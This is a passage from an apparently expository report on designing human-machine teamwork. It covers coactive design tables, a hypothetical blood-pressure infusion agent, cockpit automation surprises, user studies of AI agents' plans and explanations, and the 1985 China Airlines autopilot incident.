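Levels are still useful because somebody has to decide whether an agent may change the flow of a drug without approval, and a named level is a quick way to record that decision for a hospital board or a regulator. But the scale includes no procedure for finding out what the human and the agent need from each other. The National Academies committee reported a shortage of methods for such detailed analysis and named Johnson's work among the promising ones.

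### Coactive design, step by step

*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) sets out a method for mapping where human and machine actions depend on each other. Its main tool is the interdependence analysis table, which a team fills in before deciding who does what.

The team first breaks the task into subtasks, then lists the capacities each one needs. A capacity is any knowledge, skill, ability or resource required to do a subtask. Closing a valve, for instance, requires finding it, reaching it, gripping it, turning it and knowing when it is shut. A robot may be excellent at turning the valve but very poor at finding it, and a single entry for "close the valve" would hide that.

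Next comes the rating. The team considers at least two arrangements for each capacity, one in which the machine performs and the person supports, and one the other way round. It gives each party a colour:

| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it all | Help would make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it all, but not with complete reliability | Help would make the work more reliable |
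| Orange | Can contribute but needs help | Help is required |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colours run from good to bad only in the performer's column. In the supporter's column, orange means that the performer cannot manage without the supporter's help.

Each pair of colours shows whether an arrangement is workable. It is unworkable if the performer is red, or if the performer is orange and the supporter is red. A green performer with a red supporter can work alone, though nobody will be there to catch a mistake. If both are orange, the two must coordinate or the task fails, which Johnson et al. call a hard dependency. If both are yellow, the dependency is soft, because the performer can do the task alone but would do better with help. Designers easily overlook soft dependencies because the work usually gets done without that help.

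The design team then writes down what each party must be able to see, foresee and change for every dependency it decides to support. These become the requirements for observability, predictability and directability. They apply in both directions, since the machine may need to know what the person is doing as much as the person needs to know what the machine is doing. After building something, the team revisits the table, because a new sensor or button can change other ratings in it.

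The ratings are judgements, often made by the people building the machine. An engineer may colour a cell green because the algorithm worked in the laboratory. It is safer to fill in the table together with operators and to treat any untested green cell as yellow.

### A drug-infusion agent beside an anaesthesiologist

Suppose a company is designing an agent to control a patient's blood pressure while a surgeon repairs the aorta, the body's main artery. The agent reads the patient's pressure and decides how fast to infuse a drug that raises it by narrowing the blood vessels. The controllers of the 1990s, by contrast, kept the infusion at a rate the doctor had set. The anaesthesiologist remains responsible for the patient and can inject extra doses by hand.

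The surgeon has to clamp the aorta to work on it. When the clamp comes off, blood rushes into the legs and blood pressure can fall sharply. The ratings and numbers here are invented, and a real team would get them from clinicians and tests. In each pair of colours, the performer's colour comes first.

| Subtask | Agent performs, doctor supports | Doctor performs, agent supports | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
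| Choose the target pressure | Red, so ruled out | Green, yellow | The agent shows the target it is using and queries an unusual one |
| Read the pressure | Yellow, yellow | Yellow, yellow | The doctor can tell the agent to disregard readings for a while. The agent shows when it has stopped relying on them |
| Correct a fall in pressure (consistency conflict) | Yellow, yellow | Yellow, green | The doctor can see any correction already under way and its expected effect. The agent learns of doses given by hand |
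| Prepare for the release of the clamp (timing conflict) | Orange, orange | Yellow, green | The doctor can announce the release in advance. The agent shows what it will do before and after it |
| Find out why the pressure is falling | Orange, orange | Yellow, yellow | The agent shows whether it needs more drug than before to hold the same pressure |

In the second row, the agent gets its readings from a sensor connected to an artery, and staff disturb that sensor whenever they draw blood through the same line. The agent may not be able to distinguish this disturbance from a real change in pressure, but the doctor can, because they know that somebody is taking a sample. The agent can watch the readings every second, which the doctor cannot do. Either could do the job alone with some mistakes, so both arrangements are rated yellow. The design only has to add a way for the doctor to tell the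 agent to ignore the readings for a minute, and a sign that the agent is doing so.

The consistency conflict arises because the agent and the doctor can both correct the same problem. Suppose the target pressure is 70 millimetres of mercury and the pressure drops to 55. The agent speeds up the infusion at once, but the extra drug needs about a minute to travel down the tube and take effect. Half a minute later the doctor looks up, sees 55 and no sign of recovery, and injects a dose. Then both corrections take effect and the pressure shoots up to 105, so the agent stops the infusion. A few minutes later the injected dose wears off, and the pressure falls again with almost no drug on its way.

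Neither party did anything foolish. The doctor could not tell whether the agent had done nothing or had acted but the drug had not yet arrived, and the agent had no information about the injection. Showing the flow rate would help with observability, but the doctor would still have to do arithmetic in a hurry, so the team should also ask for predictability in the form of an expected pressure for the next two minutes. For directability, the doctor needs a way to report a dose given by hand so that the agent allows for it in its corrections.

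The timing conflict involves only one correction, made at the wrong moment. While the clamp is on, the pressure above it tends to run high, so the agent slows the drug. The surgeon then says that the clamp is coming off in a minute. The doctor wants to increase the drug now, before the pressure falls, but the agent is still reducing it because the pressure is high. Better control of the pump would not solve this, because the agent doesn't know that the clamp is about to come off, although everyone else in the room has heard it. The doctor's help is therefore required, so both cells are orange.

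The last row matters because a capable agent can mask a problem. If the patient is slowly bleeding, the agent keeps the blood pressure normal by infusing more and more of the drug, much as the autopilot on the icy aircraft kept the wings level. The doctor has to be able to see the rising dose, because it is the evidence that something is wrong.

From the table, the team identifies three workable ways to run the operation. The agent can adjust the drug by itself, with the doctor telling it about the clamp and any doses given by hand. It can propose each change and wait for approval. Or the doctor can control the drug by hand while the agent watches and warns. Requests for approval would bunch together when the clamp comes off, which is when the doctor has least time to read them, so the second arrangement is less cautious than it looks. Manual control is slower, but the team needs it as a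 fallback, and it works only if the doctor knows the current flow when they take over. Supporting more than one arrangement takes more work, but it lets the doctor switch when one stops working. How to display the expected pressure and what sort of control should report a dose are separate design problems.

### The DARPA robotics contests

The best-known evidence for coactive design comes from contests that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held between 2013 and 2015 to develop robots that could help after disasters. In the first contest, 26 teams from eight countries controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to drive a vehicle, walk over rough ground, and connect a hose and open a valve. DARPA restricted and delayed the data passing between robot and operator. The IHMC team, which included several of the method's creators, won with 52 points out of 60, and the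 runner-up had 39.

Johnson et al. used this contest as their main example. A person could easily pick out a hose in a jumble of sensor data, which was hard for the robot, but the robot was better at working out how to move its arm to the hose. IHMC could therefore let the operator point out the hose and the robot plan the reach, and put its effort into the exchange between them, for example by previewing a movement before the robot made it. A team working only on the robot's autonomy might instead have spent months on recognition software.

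IHMC then came second in two contests with physical robots, the trials in December 2013 and the finals in June 2015. In the finals, its robot completed all eight tasks in about 50 minutes, while the winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44. In both contests, IHMC did better than any other team using the same model of robot, Atlas.

Every team in the first contest had the same simulated robot, so better hardware cannot explain that win. Luck is also unlikely to explain three strong results in a row. These results show that engineers can use the method to build a system that works very well, and do so by a real deadline.

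They cannot show how much of the success was due to the method. IHMC was already known for its walking software, and a robot that rarely falls over scores points regardless of how its designers divided the work. Nobody had the same engineers build a second system without the table, and there was no comparison between otherwise similar teams with and without it. The method's creators were on the team, so other teams might benefit less from it.

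The contests also differed from an operating room in ways that favoured the robot teams. Their operators were specialists who knew the system well and had no other duties. The robot could usually stand still while they thought, whereas a patient's blood pressure can keep falling while the doctor decides what to do.

### How often the parties need to update each other

The table shows that the agent needs updates from the doctor, but not how often it needs them or how much of the doctor's time they take. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2026) try to account for both by treating coordination as work in its own right and modeling it with the same tools as the rest of the task.

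The model is a network whose nodes represent either functions, such as planning a route, or resources, such as the planned route. Arrows show which resources each function uses and which it produces. The designer then adds the functions that exist only for coordination: monitoring the robot, anticipating what it will do and redirecting it. If one party's function uses a resource that the other produces, the two have to coordinate.

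IJtsma and Hargis applied this to a ground robot crossing a debris field with a remote operator. They compared ways of dividing the work by modularity, the share of links that stay within one party's role minus the share expected by chance. A higher value should mean less coordination. Some functions were fixed to one party, and three could go to either. The best division of those three scored 0.082. In the worst, which scored −0.163, the operator planned the route while the robot located the obstacles and worked out its own position, so the operator depended on the robot for nearly everything that planning requires. The infusion arrangement in which the agent proposes each change and the doctor approves it has a similar weakness, because the doctor decides but the agent holds much of the information.

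IJtsma and Hargis then ran the network as a simulation. Each time the robot reached a waypoint, the program checked the age of the planned route. If the route was older than a set limit, someone had to replan it and might first have to look for obstacles again. Across 135 runs, they varied that limit and how far ahead the operator and robot could plan, and counted how often one used information the other had supplied.

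The robot drove into unsafe ground on an outdated plan when there were too few updates, while too many made extra work for the parties with little benefit. The minimum number of exchanges needed fell as the planning distance grew. In one pair of runs, the route could be 100 seconds old with the longer planning distance, compared with 35 seconds with the shorter one. Each planning session may take more thought when the distance is longer, but the operator can choose when to do it.

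A designer could use the same reasoning for the infusion agent. If, during a quiet spell, the doctor can enter the surgeon's plan for the next half hour, the agent needs fewer reports when the clamp comes off. The doctor then only has to correct the time if the surgeon runs late.

The simulated operator and robot act instantly and never make mistakes. IJtsma and Hargis designed them this way because they reasoned that a strategy that is difficult for perfect partners will certainly be difficult for real ones. But a strategy that looks easy in the model may still overwhelm a person. They have applied the method only to this simulated case and have not yet tested whether it helps designers build better systems. For one doctor and one agent, a table and a timeline may be enough. The network should be more useful when several people and machines depend on each other and there are too many links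 to trace by hand.

### When the exchange itself goes wrong

A yellow cell shows that a machine is less than fully reliable but not how it fails, and the kind of failure affects what the operator does next. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a way to examine this early in a project. They draw the person and the machine as two loops side by side. Each observes, interprets, decides and acts, often at very different speeds. They then mark every point where information passes from one loop to the other.

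At each crossing the team asks a standard set of questions. Some are about the machine's output:

- How often is it acceptable, and do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same answer?
- Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the answer?
- Does the machine take account of uncertain data, and show how sure it is?
- Does it get worse gradually, or suddenly, near the limits of what its designers planned for?

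Others concern the person, who may use the output as the designers intended, rely on it when they should not, or stop using it altogether. The team rewrites each general failure in terms of the actual job and traces its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

The example is a hypothetical assistant for air traffic controllers that recommends where to fit an unexpected arrival into the landing sequence. It is based on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. The assistant's recommendation might keep changing or take too long to understand. Tracing these problems backwards, the team finds that unusual data or small changes in the input could cause them. Tracing them forwards, the team finds that the controller may stop reading recommendations, including good ones, after seeing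 several useless ones. The controller may also accept a recommendation without understanding it because there is no time to do anything else.

The table would not have revealed either danger, because it records whether a party can help, not what a person learns to do after a month of bad help. Larwood and colleagues describe the approach as a starting point. They give no fixed procedure for the tracing, and their example is a demonstration on paper, so it cannot show how many real failures a team would catch.

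Applying the questions to the infusion agent reveals a problem with one requirement in the table. The doctor is supposed to see the pressure that the agent expects two minutes ahead. If that forecast shifts with every small change in the readings, the doctor will learn to ignore it, and the consistency conflict will return even though the display meets its specification. The designers could steady the forecast by updating it only when the readings have changed by more than a set amount. But the forecast would then be slower to show a real fall, and they would have to ask anaesthesiologists how much delay is acceptable.

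## Showing the operator what the machine is doing and will do next

The infusion agent's two-minute forecast is meant to keep the doctor from acting on a mistaken idea of what the agent is doing. Such mistaken ideas lead to automation surprises, in which the machine does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. Most of what researchers know about these surprises comes from airline cockpits. More recent experiments have tested what people learn from the plans and explanations that AI agents display, with less encouraging results than the designers hoped for.

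### How a surprise develops

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an incident on a Boeing 737. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did, but they didn't change the cruise altitude in the flight computer. When the aircraft later reached the descent point shown on the display, the autopilot, automatic throttle and descent mode were all engaged, yet it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out why, they were well past the descent point. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft up to its speed limit.

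According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide, and all three were present here. First, the machine acts without an immediate command, as this aircraft did when it slowed down. Second, the operator's mental model of the machine has a gap; these pilots did not realise that the old altitude entry would hold up the descent. Third, the feedback is weak; here, the displayed descent point and the engaged modes suggested that the aircraft was about to descend.

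The operator then keeps acting on a mistaken idea of what the machine is doing, often for some time, because nothing contradicts it. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered the mismatch when the aircraft behaved oddly, not from the displays of what the automation was doing. By the time they notice, there may be too little time to recover.

Many surprises involve modes, the settings that determine how a machine responds to its inputs. A mode error occurs when an operator does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. In simple devices this happens because the operator forgot which mode they had chosen, but a flight computer also switches modes by itself. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb and the speed drifts out of range, the computer drops the requested climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe. The climb rate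 may then change dramatically, although neither pilot has touched anything. Pilots therefore have to keep track of the computer's mode changes as well as their own.

### What pilots missed

Sarter and Woods studied these problems in three ways. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and nearly half said there were modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so these shares may be too high for the airline as a whole. The descriptions of individual incidents are more useful, and 28 of them concerned mode changes the pilot had not commanded.

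They then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but some pilots who could describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

The third study was an experiment built around the problems found in the first two. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and how they answered questions along the way. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. The unusual situations went much worse:

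| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aborting a take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left out this step |
| Accelerating for take-off | Which two main mode labels will appear | 5 of 20 named both |
| Descending to land | At what height the mode for breaking off the landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
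| Having to turn away late in an approach | How to get out of the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

The observer also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct descent path to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and the only warning flag was on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the display, so removing a symbol is evidently a poor way to alert pilots to a failure.

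Experience helped less than one might expect, as the two groups differed markedly on only three of the tasks. Some pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods think weak feedback is partly responsible. A pilot who never sees what the automation did cannot find out that they misunderstood it.

Many of the results in the table are answers to questions, and a pilot who answers wrongly might still respond correctly when the throttle levers start to move. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested detection more directly. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches by choosing a descent angle. During one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to the mode that controls descent rate, recreating the mode confusion that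 preceded the 1992 crash near Strasbourg. The aircraft began to sink much too fast. Ten of the twelve pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was significantly off its path.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, later studied pilots of the more autonomous Airbus A320 in a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a whole flight with its usual tasks and interruptions. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest this may be because the A320's systems act more independently and are more closely linked. Operators can avoid giving a wrong command by being careful, but to step in they first have to notice what the automation is doing.

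None of these studies compared the existing displays with better ones in otherwise identical cockpits, so they cannot show how many surprises a better display would prevent. Some of the mistakes in the table might disappear with more training. But Woods and Sarter say that telling pilots to watch the mode labels more closely has generally not worked. One pilot told them that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it".

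### Why more autonomy needs more feedback

In the glideslope test, a pilot could in principle have learned everything that mattered from the instruments. This is why Woods and Sarter distinguish observability from data availability. Data are available if they are present somewhere in some form. Observability depends on how much mental work a particular person needs to understand them at a particular moment. A value on the fourth page of a menu is available, but a busy pilot has to remember that it exists, find it, and combine it with values from other screens. Woods and Sarter propose a demanding test of displays: whether they help people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

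Christoffersen and Woods argue in their 2002 chapter that the need for this kind of feedback grows as machines become more autonomous. An operator who commands each action knows roughly what the machine is doing, but can infer much less from the last command when the machine carries out a long sequence and chooses some of the steps itself. The displays have to supply the missing information. Operators need to see what the machine is doing and will do next "relative to the state of the process". An anaesthesiologist, for instance, has to see the drug flow together with the blood pressure it is meant to control. Teams that leave the display until after they have added autonomy are likely to find that the software does not record why it acted.

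In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of increasing an agent's autonomy without increasing its feedback. Twenty-four students played a computer game in which a person and a software agent fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The players could not see each other. The agent never made a mistake, but it reported only that it had completed a task. Each student played four versions, ranging from commanding the agent's every move to giving a single command and letting it decide the rest.

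As the agent became more autonomous, the students found it less demanding to manage but became less aware of what it was doing and would do next. In the most autonomous version, the student and the agent were more often carrying blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting the trip, and the agent blocked the student's way into a room far more often. These coordination failures happened even though the agent worked exactly as designed.

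The effect on overall performance is less certain, because differences in completion time were not statistically significant. The most autonomous version was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but about 75% would be expected if all four versions were equally fast. Johnson and colleagues also did not test a version with high autonomy and good feedback, so the experiment supports Christoffersen and Woods's account of the problem more than the remedy they propose.

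### From mode labels to a moving map

The flight deck of the 1990s had a good and a bad example of feedback. The bad one was the mode labels, a row of short abbreviations at the edge of the main flight display. Each label names the active mode. To learn anything from it, a pilot has to notice it has changed, remember what that mode does, look up its target on another panel, and work out what the aircraft will do.

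The moving map is a good example because it draws the programmed route ahead of the aircraft. If the next turn goes the wrong way, the pilot can see it before the aircraft starts to turn, without first having to suspect a fault or remember how the navigation mode works.

The map showed only the horizontal path. Pilots had no comparable picture of the vertical path, and vertical navigation accounted for the largest group of problems in the survey. Many pilots said they could not visualise the vertical path the computer had calculated. This fits the argument for maps but does not prove it, because vertical navigation is also more complicated. Woods and Sarter acknowledge that a good vertical display is much harder to design, since it has to combine height, position and time.

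A map can mislead too, if it shows a plan that the machine is not following. In the simulator experiment, pilots sometimes entered a new route or target and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees and two of the fourteen experienced pilots did this at least once. A display that predicts the machine's behavior should therefore show what the machine will do with its present settings, and make any plan that is entered but inactive look clearly different.

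From such cases, Woods and Sarter derive three criteria for new displays. They should show transitions, meaning changes and events as well as the current state. They should show the future, including what should happen next and when. And they should show patterns, so that an operator can pick up something abnormal at a glance without reading and combining separate values. "Easy to understand" is no use as a contract requirement, but a design team can turn each of these criteria into something that a display passes or fails. For the infusion agent, they might look like this:

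| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | The screen marks every change the agent makes by itself, gives the cause, and keeps the mark visible for several minutes | While doctors are busy with something else, the agent stops relying on the pressure sensor. Count how many can say within 50 seconds what changed and why |
| Future | The screen shows the agent's next expected change, its time and what would trigger it | Freeze the simulation, ask what the agent will do in the next two minutes, then compare the answers with what it does |
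| Patterns | Drug flow, blood pressure and the expected course of both appear together | Show the screen for two seconds and ask whether anything is wrong, including faults that nobody has told the doctors to look for |

The 50-second limit should be based on the speed of the process, not on how well the display happens to perform. Suppose a patient can tolerate two minutes of low pressure after the drug stops. Giving a dose by hand takes ten seconds, and the drug needs another minute to work, which leaves 120 − 10 − 60 = 50 seconds for the doctor to notice and understand the problem. If busy doctors look at the screen only once a minute, a silent change of label will fail the test, however clearly it is worded. These numbers are invented, but a team can do the same subtraction for any process whose speed it knows.

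The test in the middle row resembles what psychologists call forward simulation, in which people predict what a machine will decide. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses 20 such predictions per person, with two equally common outcomes, so guessing gives 50%. A team also has to allow for guessing. If the infusion agent leaves the flow alone in nine out of ten two-minute periods, a doctor who always answers "no change" will score 90% without understanding the agent. Most of the test should therefore come from moments just before the agent acts.

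### When the machine talks too much

Adding messages so that operators miss nothing creates the opposite problem, too many interruptions. One complaint Woods and Sarter heard from pilots was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." One of their examples is a sound that plays whenever the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's trim, the setting that keeps it balanced in flight. The sound would be accurate, but the autopilot adjusts the trim so often that crews would soon ignore the sound or look for a way to silence it, and would then miss it when it mattered.

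Systems often accumulate too many alarms because somebody adds one after each incident, and each alarm makes sense when considered alone. During a serious failure, many of them go off together. Woods and Sarter therefore recommend designing messages as a set and testing each one against the others that could appear at the same moment. The main choices for each message are when it appears, how strongly it draws attention, and how much detail it gives.

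If the infusion agent expects a drug to run out in half an hour, the message can wait until after the surgeon has released the clamp, and a small mark with the drug's name and the time is enough. If the agent has stopped relying on the pressure sensor because a nurse is drawing blood, the screen should show this at once but silently, since people in the room already know about the blood sample. If the infusion has stopped, the agent should interrupt with a sound even at the busiest moment and report which drug stopped and how long ago. As the agent nears the limit of what it can handle, its messages about this should build up gradually, especially when somebody may have to take over.

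Operators differ in how much routine reporting they want. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried commercial AI agents. Some wanted to see only the finished result and others wanted regular updates, which is a good reason to make the amount of routine detail adjustable. But 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and many users of one agent, OpenAI's Operator, did not realise anything had gone wrong. The agent generally froze without a message, and people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. An agent should always tell the operator when it is stuck, even if routine updates are turned off.

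Another way to limit the volume is to layer the detail. Nolan (2023), in a talk for engineers who keep online services running, recommends a summary from which operators can open every detail, including exact times, along with a reason for each automated action. Nolan also warns against summaries that strongly suggest a cause. The engineer may follow the suggestion and stop looking for other causes, and automated diagnoses are least trustworthy in the unusual failures that bring an engineer in.

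### Plans, progress reports and explanations from AI agents

Many coding agents built on language models now have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes its steps before carrying them out. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes one for spreadsheets. The agent asks about anything ambiguous, the user edits the plan and can run part of it, and the agent marks the status of each step as it goes. In principle, this shows the user both when the agent moves between steps and what it will do next.

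A wrong plan can look as plausible to the operator as a right one, for instance when the agent lacks knowledge that everyone in the office takes for granted. Operators may find a missing step especially hard to catch, since it doesn't appear on the screen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used AI-written plans with deliberately missing, unnecessary and misordered steps, and a team could do the same to find out which errors its own operators catch.

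Progress reports have a similar weakness. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's display listed its plan, each action and the action's purpose, with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. The most common error, which occurred in six cases, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed two.

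In the second study, twelve participants judged finished answers using three new displays, with these results:

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of what a correct answer requires, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

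The tasks differed between displays, so question difficulty may explain some of this gap. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A sensible series of steps can still contain one wrong price, and a picture of the steps draws attention away from the price. The list of assumptions helped some participants find errors because it included the agent's guesses, such as whether the family lived in the state. Participants also valued seeing what the agent had failed to find.

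For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features in one interface. The next twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, so their own opinion of whether the new display helped would have been misleading.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw a question that a language model had answered with yes or no, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

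The small average effect combines cases where explanations clearly helped with cases where they did harm. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model would apply again. In one case, the explanation mentioned a national programme that gives pupils free or cheap lunches, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils are sure to get lunch. Explanations helped little when the new question changed a condition they had not mentioned. Sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

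Other experiments also find that people often misjudge how well they have checked something. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained planted errors, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the final answer. *ReTrace* (2025) turned a model's long reasoning into interactive diagrams, which some participants said made them surer of their answers. Participants judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with the diagrams and 17 of 18 with the plain text. The questions were easy, however, so even a better display could have improved accuracy only slightly.

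The most encouraging result comes from a display that slows the agent down. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent called PISTA, which pauses after each change, shows it in place and explains it. Afterwards, participants explained more fully how the spreadsheet worked than they did with an ordinary agent, and PISTA's explanations helped them catch problems they would have missed. Their trust also rose, but here their understanding improved too. Pausing is practical because spreadsheet work can be delayed. An agent controlling blood pressure cannot stop after every adjustment, so its designers would have to limit this kind of display to set-up and later review.

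These studies are small, and most test whether people can find mistakes in finished work, which is easier to test than whether they can predict the agent's next action. Several used models that are now well out of date. Newer agents make fewer mistakes like the aquarium one, but that may make checking harder, since people are poor at watching for rare events. Subject to those limits, the displays that improved understanding or error-finding gave people something specific to check or apply, such as a rule, an assumption, a missing fact or a single change shown where it happened. The flowchart and the more persuasive explanations mostly gave people reasons to feel that the agent knew what it was doing.

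A useful explanation from the infusion agent could be a single line saying that it will increase the drug if the pressure stays below 65 for 20 seconds. The doctor can apply that rule the next time the pressure falls and see whether the agent follows it. Doctors might well rate a fluent paragraph about why the pressure fell last time higher in a satisfaction survey. To compare the displays, the team should ask doctors to predict the agent's next action and say how sure they are, and record the two answers separately. If a new display makes doctors more confident but no more accurate, it has made them less likely to check the agent.

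## Redirecting the machine and handing work back and forth

An anaesthesiologist who can predict the infusion agent's next action may still disagree with it. For example, the agent may be about to slow the drug just as the surgeon prepares to release the clamp. With many machines, the anaesthesiologist can change the outcome only by switching the machine off.

### Why an off switch is not enough

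Woods and Sarter liken this arrangement to an agent that tells its operator "either you do it or I'll do it". While the agent does the job, it gets no benefit from what the doctor knows. The doctor usually takes over because something is going wrong, and then loses the agent's constant monitoring of the pressure when it would help most. Woods and Sarter report that earlier research in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation found this a poor way to combine a person and a machine, but they give no figures for how much worse it is.

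Operators are also slow to switch out of a mode. Some pilots spent too long trying to get a mode to do what they had programmed when they could have changed to a simpler one. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off".

Every agent needs an off switch, for when it is doing something dangerous or nobody can work out what it is doing. Christoffersen and Woods also want operators to be able to redirect the machine "fluently", which can reasonably be read to mean that a small correction should take little effort.

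### Options between automatic and manual

There are at least four ways to change part of what a machine does:

| Option | Example | What it costs the operator | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The doctor caps the flow of the drug | Remembering that the cap is there, and lifting it later | The operator knows what must not happen and doesn't mind how the machine does the rest |
| Changed goal | The doctor lowers the target pressure from 70 to 65 | Working out how the machine will pursue the new goal | The machine's method is sound but priorities have changed |
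| Partial takeover | The doctor gives one drug by hand while the agent controls another | Keeping two sets of actions consistent, and watching the part the machine still has | One part needs knowledge the machine lacks and has little effect on the rest |
| Approval point | A software agent prepares to delete old records and waits for an engineer | Reading and judging each proposal while the work waits | The action is rare, hard to undo and can wait |

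Woods and Sarter note that operators sometimes want to dictate each step of one part of a problem, and sometimes want only to nudge the whole thing in another direction. Supporting both is difficult, and Woods and Sarter expect it to take repeated rounds of analysis.

Instructions can also conflict. If the doctor caps the flow at 10 millilitres an hour and the patient needs 12 to stay at the target pressure, the agent can't follow both. The designers have to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, presumably the cap, and the agent has to report when the cap starts to prevent it from maintaining the target pressure. Otherwise the doctor may not remember why the pressure is falling.

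Approval requests bunch together in busy periods, and the queue grows if one person handles requests from several agents. One remedy is to approve a range beforehand. The doctor could allow any flow up to 15 for the next half hour, and the agent would then need to ask only for a higher flow.

None of these options makes up for poor feedback. According to the National Academies report, people working with intermediate levels of automation know more about the situation than those working with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problems of being "out of the loop", or no longer involved in moment-to-moment control. Taking over only part of the work can even make matters worse, as one airline captain found, because it draws the operator's attention to that part.

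### How a growing fault stays hidden

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, made this the first of three cases for the view that accidents blamed on too much automation come from too little feedback. The US National Transportation Safety Board had already reconstructed the flight almost second by second. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives this sequence:

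- **About 10:10.** The engine fails to speed up with the other three. The flight engineer tries to restore it.
- **10:11.** Uneven thrust starts pulling the aircraft to the right. The autopilot turns the control wheel 6 to 10 degrees to the left, which keeps the wings nearly level.
- **10:12:42.** The engine stops altogether. The aircraft slows, and the autopilot needs more and more correction. It can't move the rudder, which is what the situation called for.
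- **10:14.** The heading has drifted by only about 4 degrees.
- **10:14:30.** The captain, worried about the falling speed, takes over the up-and-down part of the autopilot's job to lower the nose. He leaves the steering to the autopilot. The aircraft is already banking 20 degrees to the right.
- **10:14:50.** The nose is not coming down fast enough, so he disconnects the autopilot. The wheel is about 23 degrees to the left, and the bank has passed 45 degrees.

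The aircraft rolled over and fell into cloud, where neither pilot could tell which way up it was. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after they came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously hurt.

Norman summarizes the accident as the autopilot reaching its limit and leaving the crew no time. The NTSB's details show that the autopilot never disconnected itself. It stayed on while the aircraft rolled, with no correction left to give, until the captain switched it off for an unrelated reason. An alarm that sounds only when the autopilot disconnects itself would have stayed silent throughout.

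The details also show the danger of partial takeover. The captain had taken over control of the nose and the speed, so he was watching the airspeed indicator. Although the instrument that showed the bank was right beside it, he didn't notice the bank until he disconnected the autopilot.

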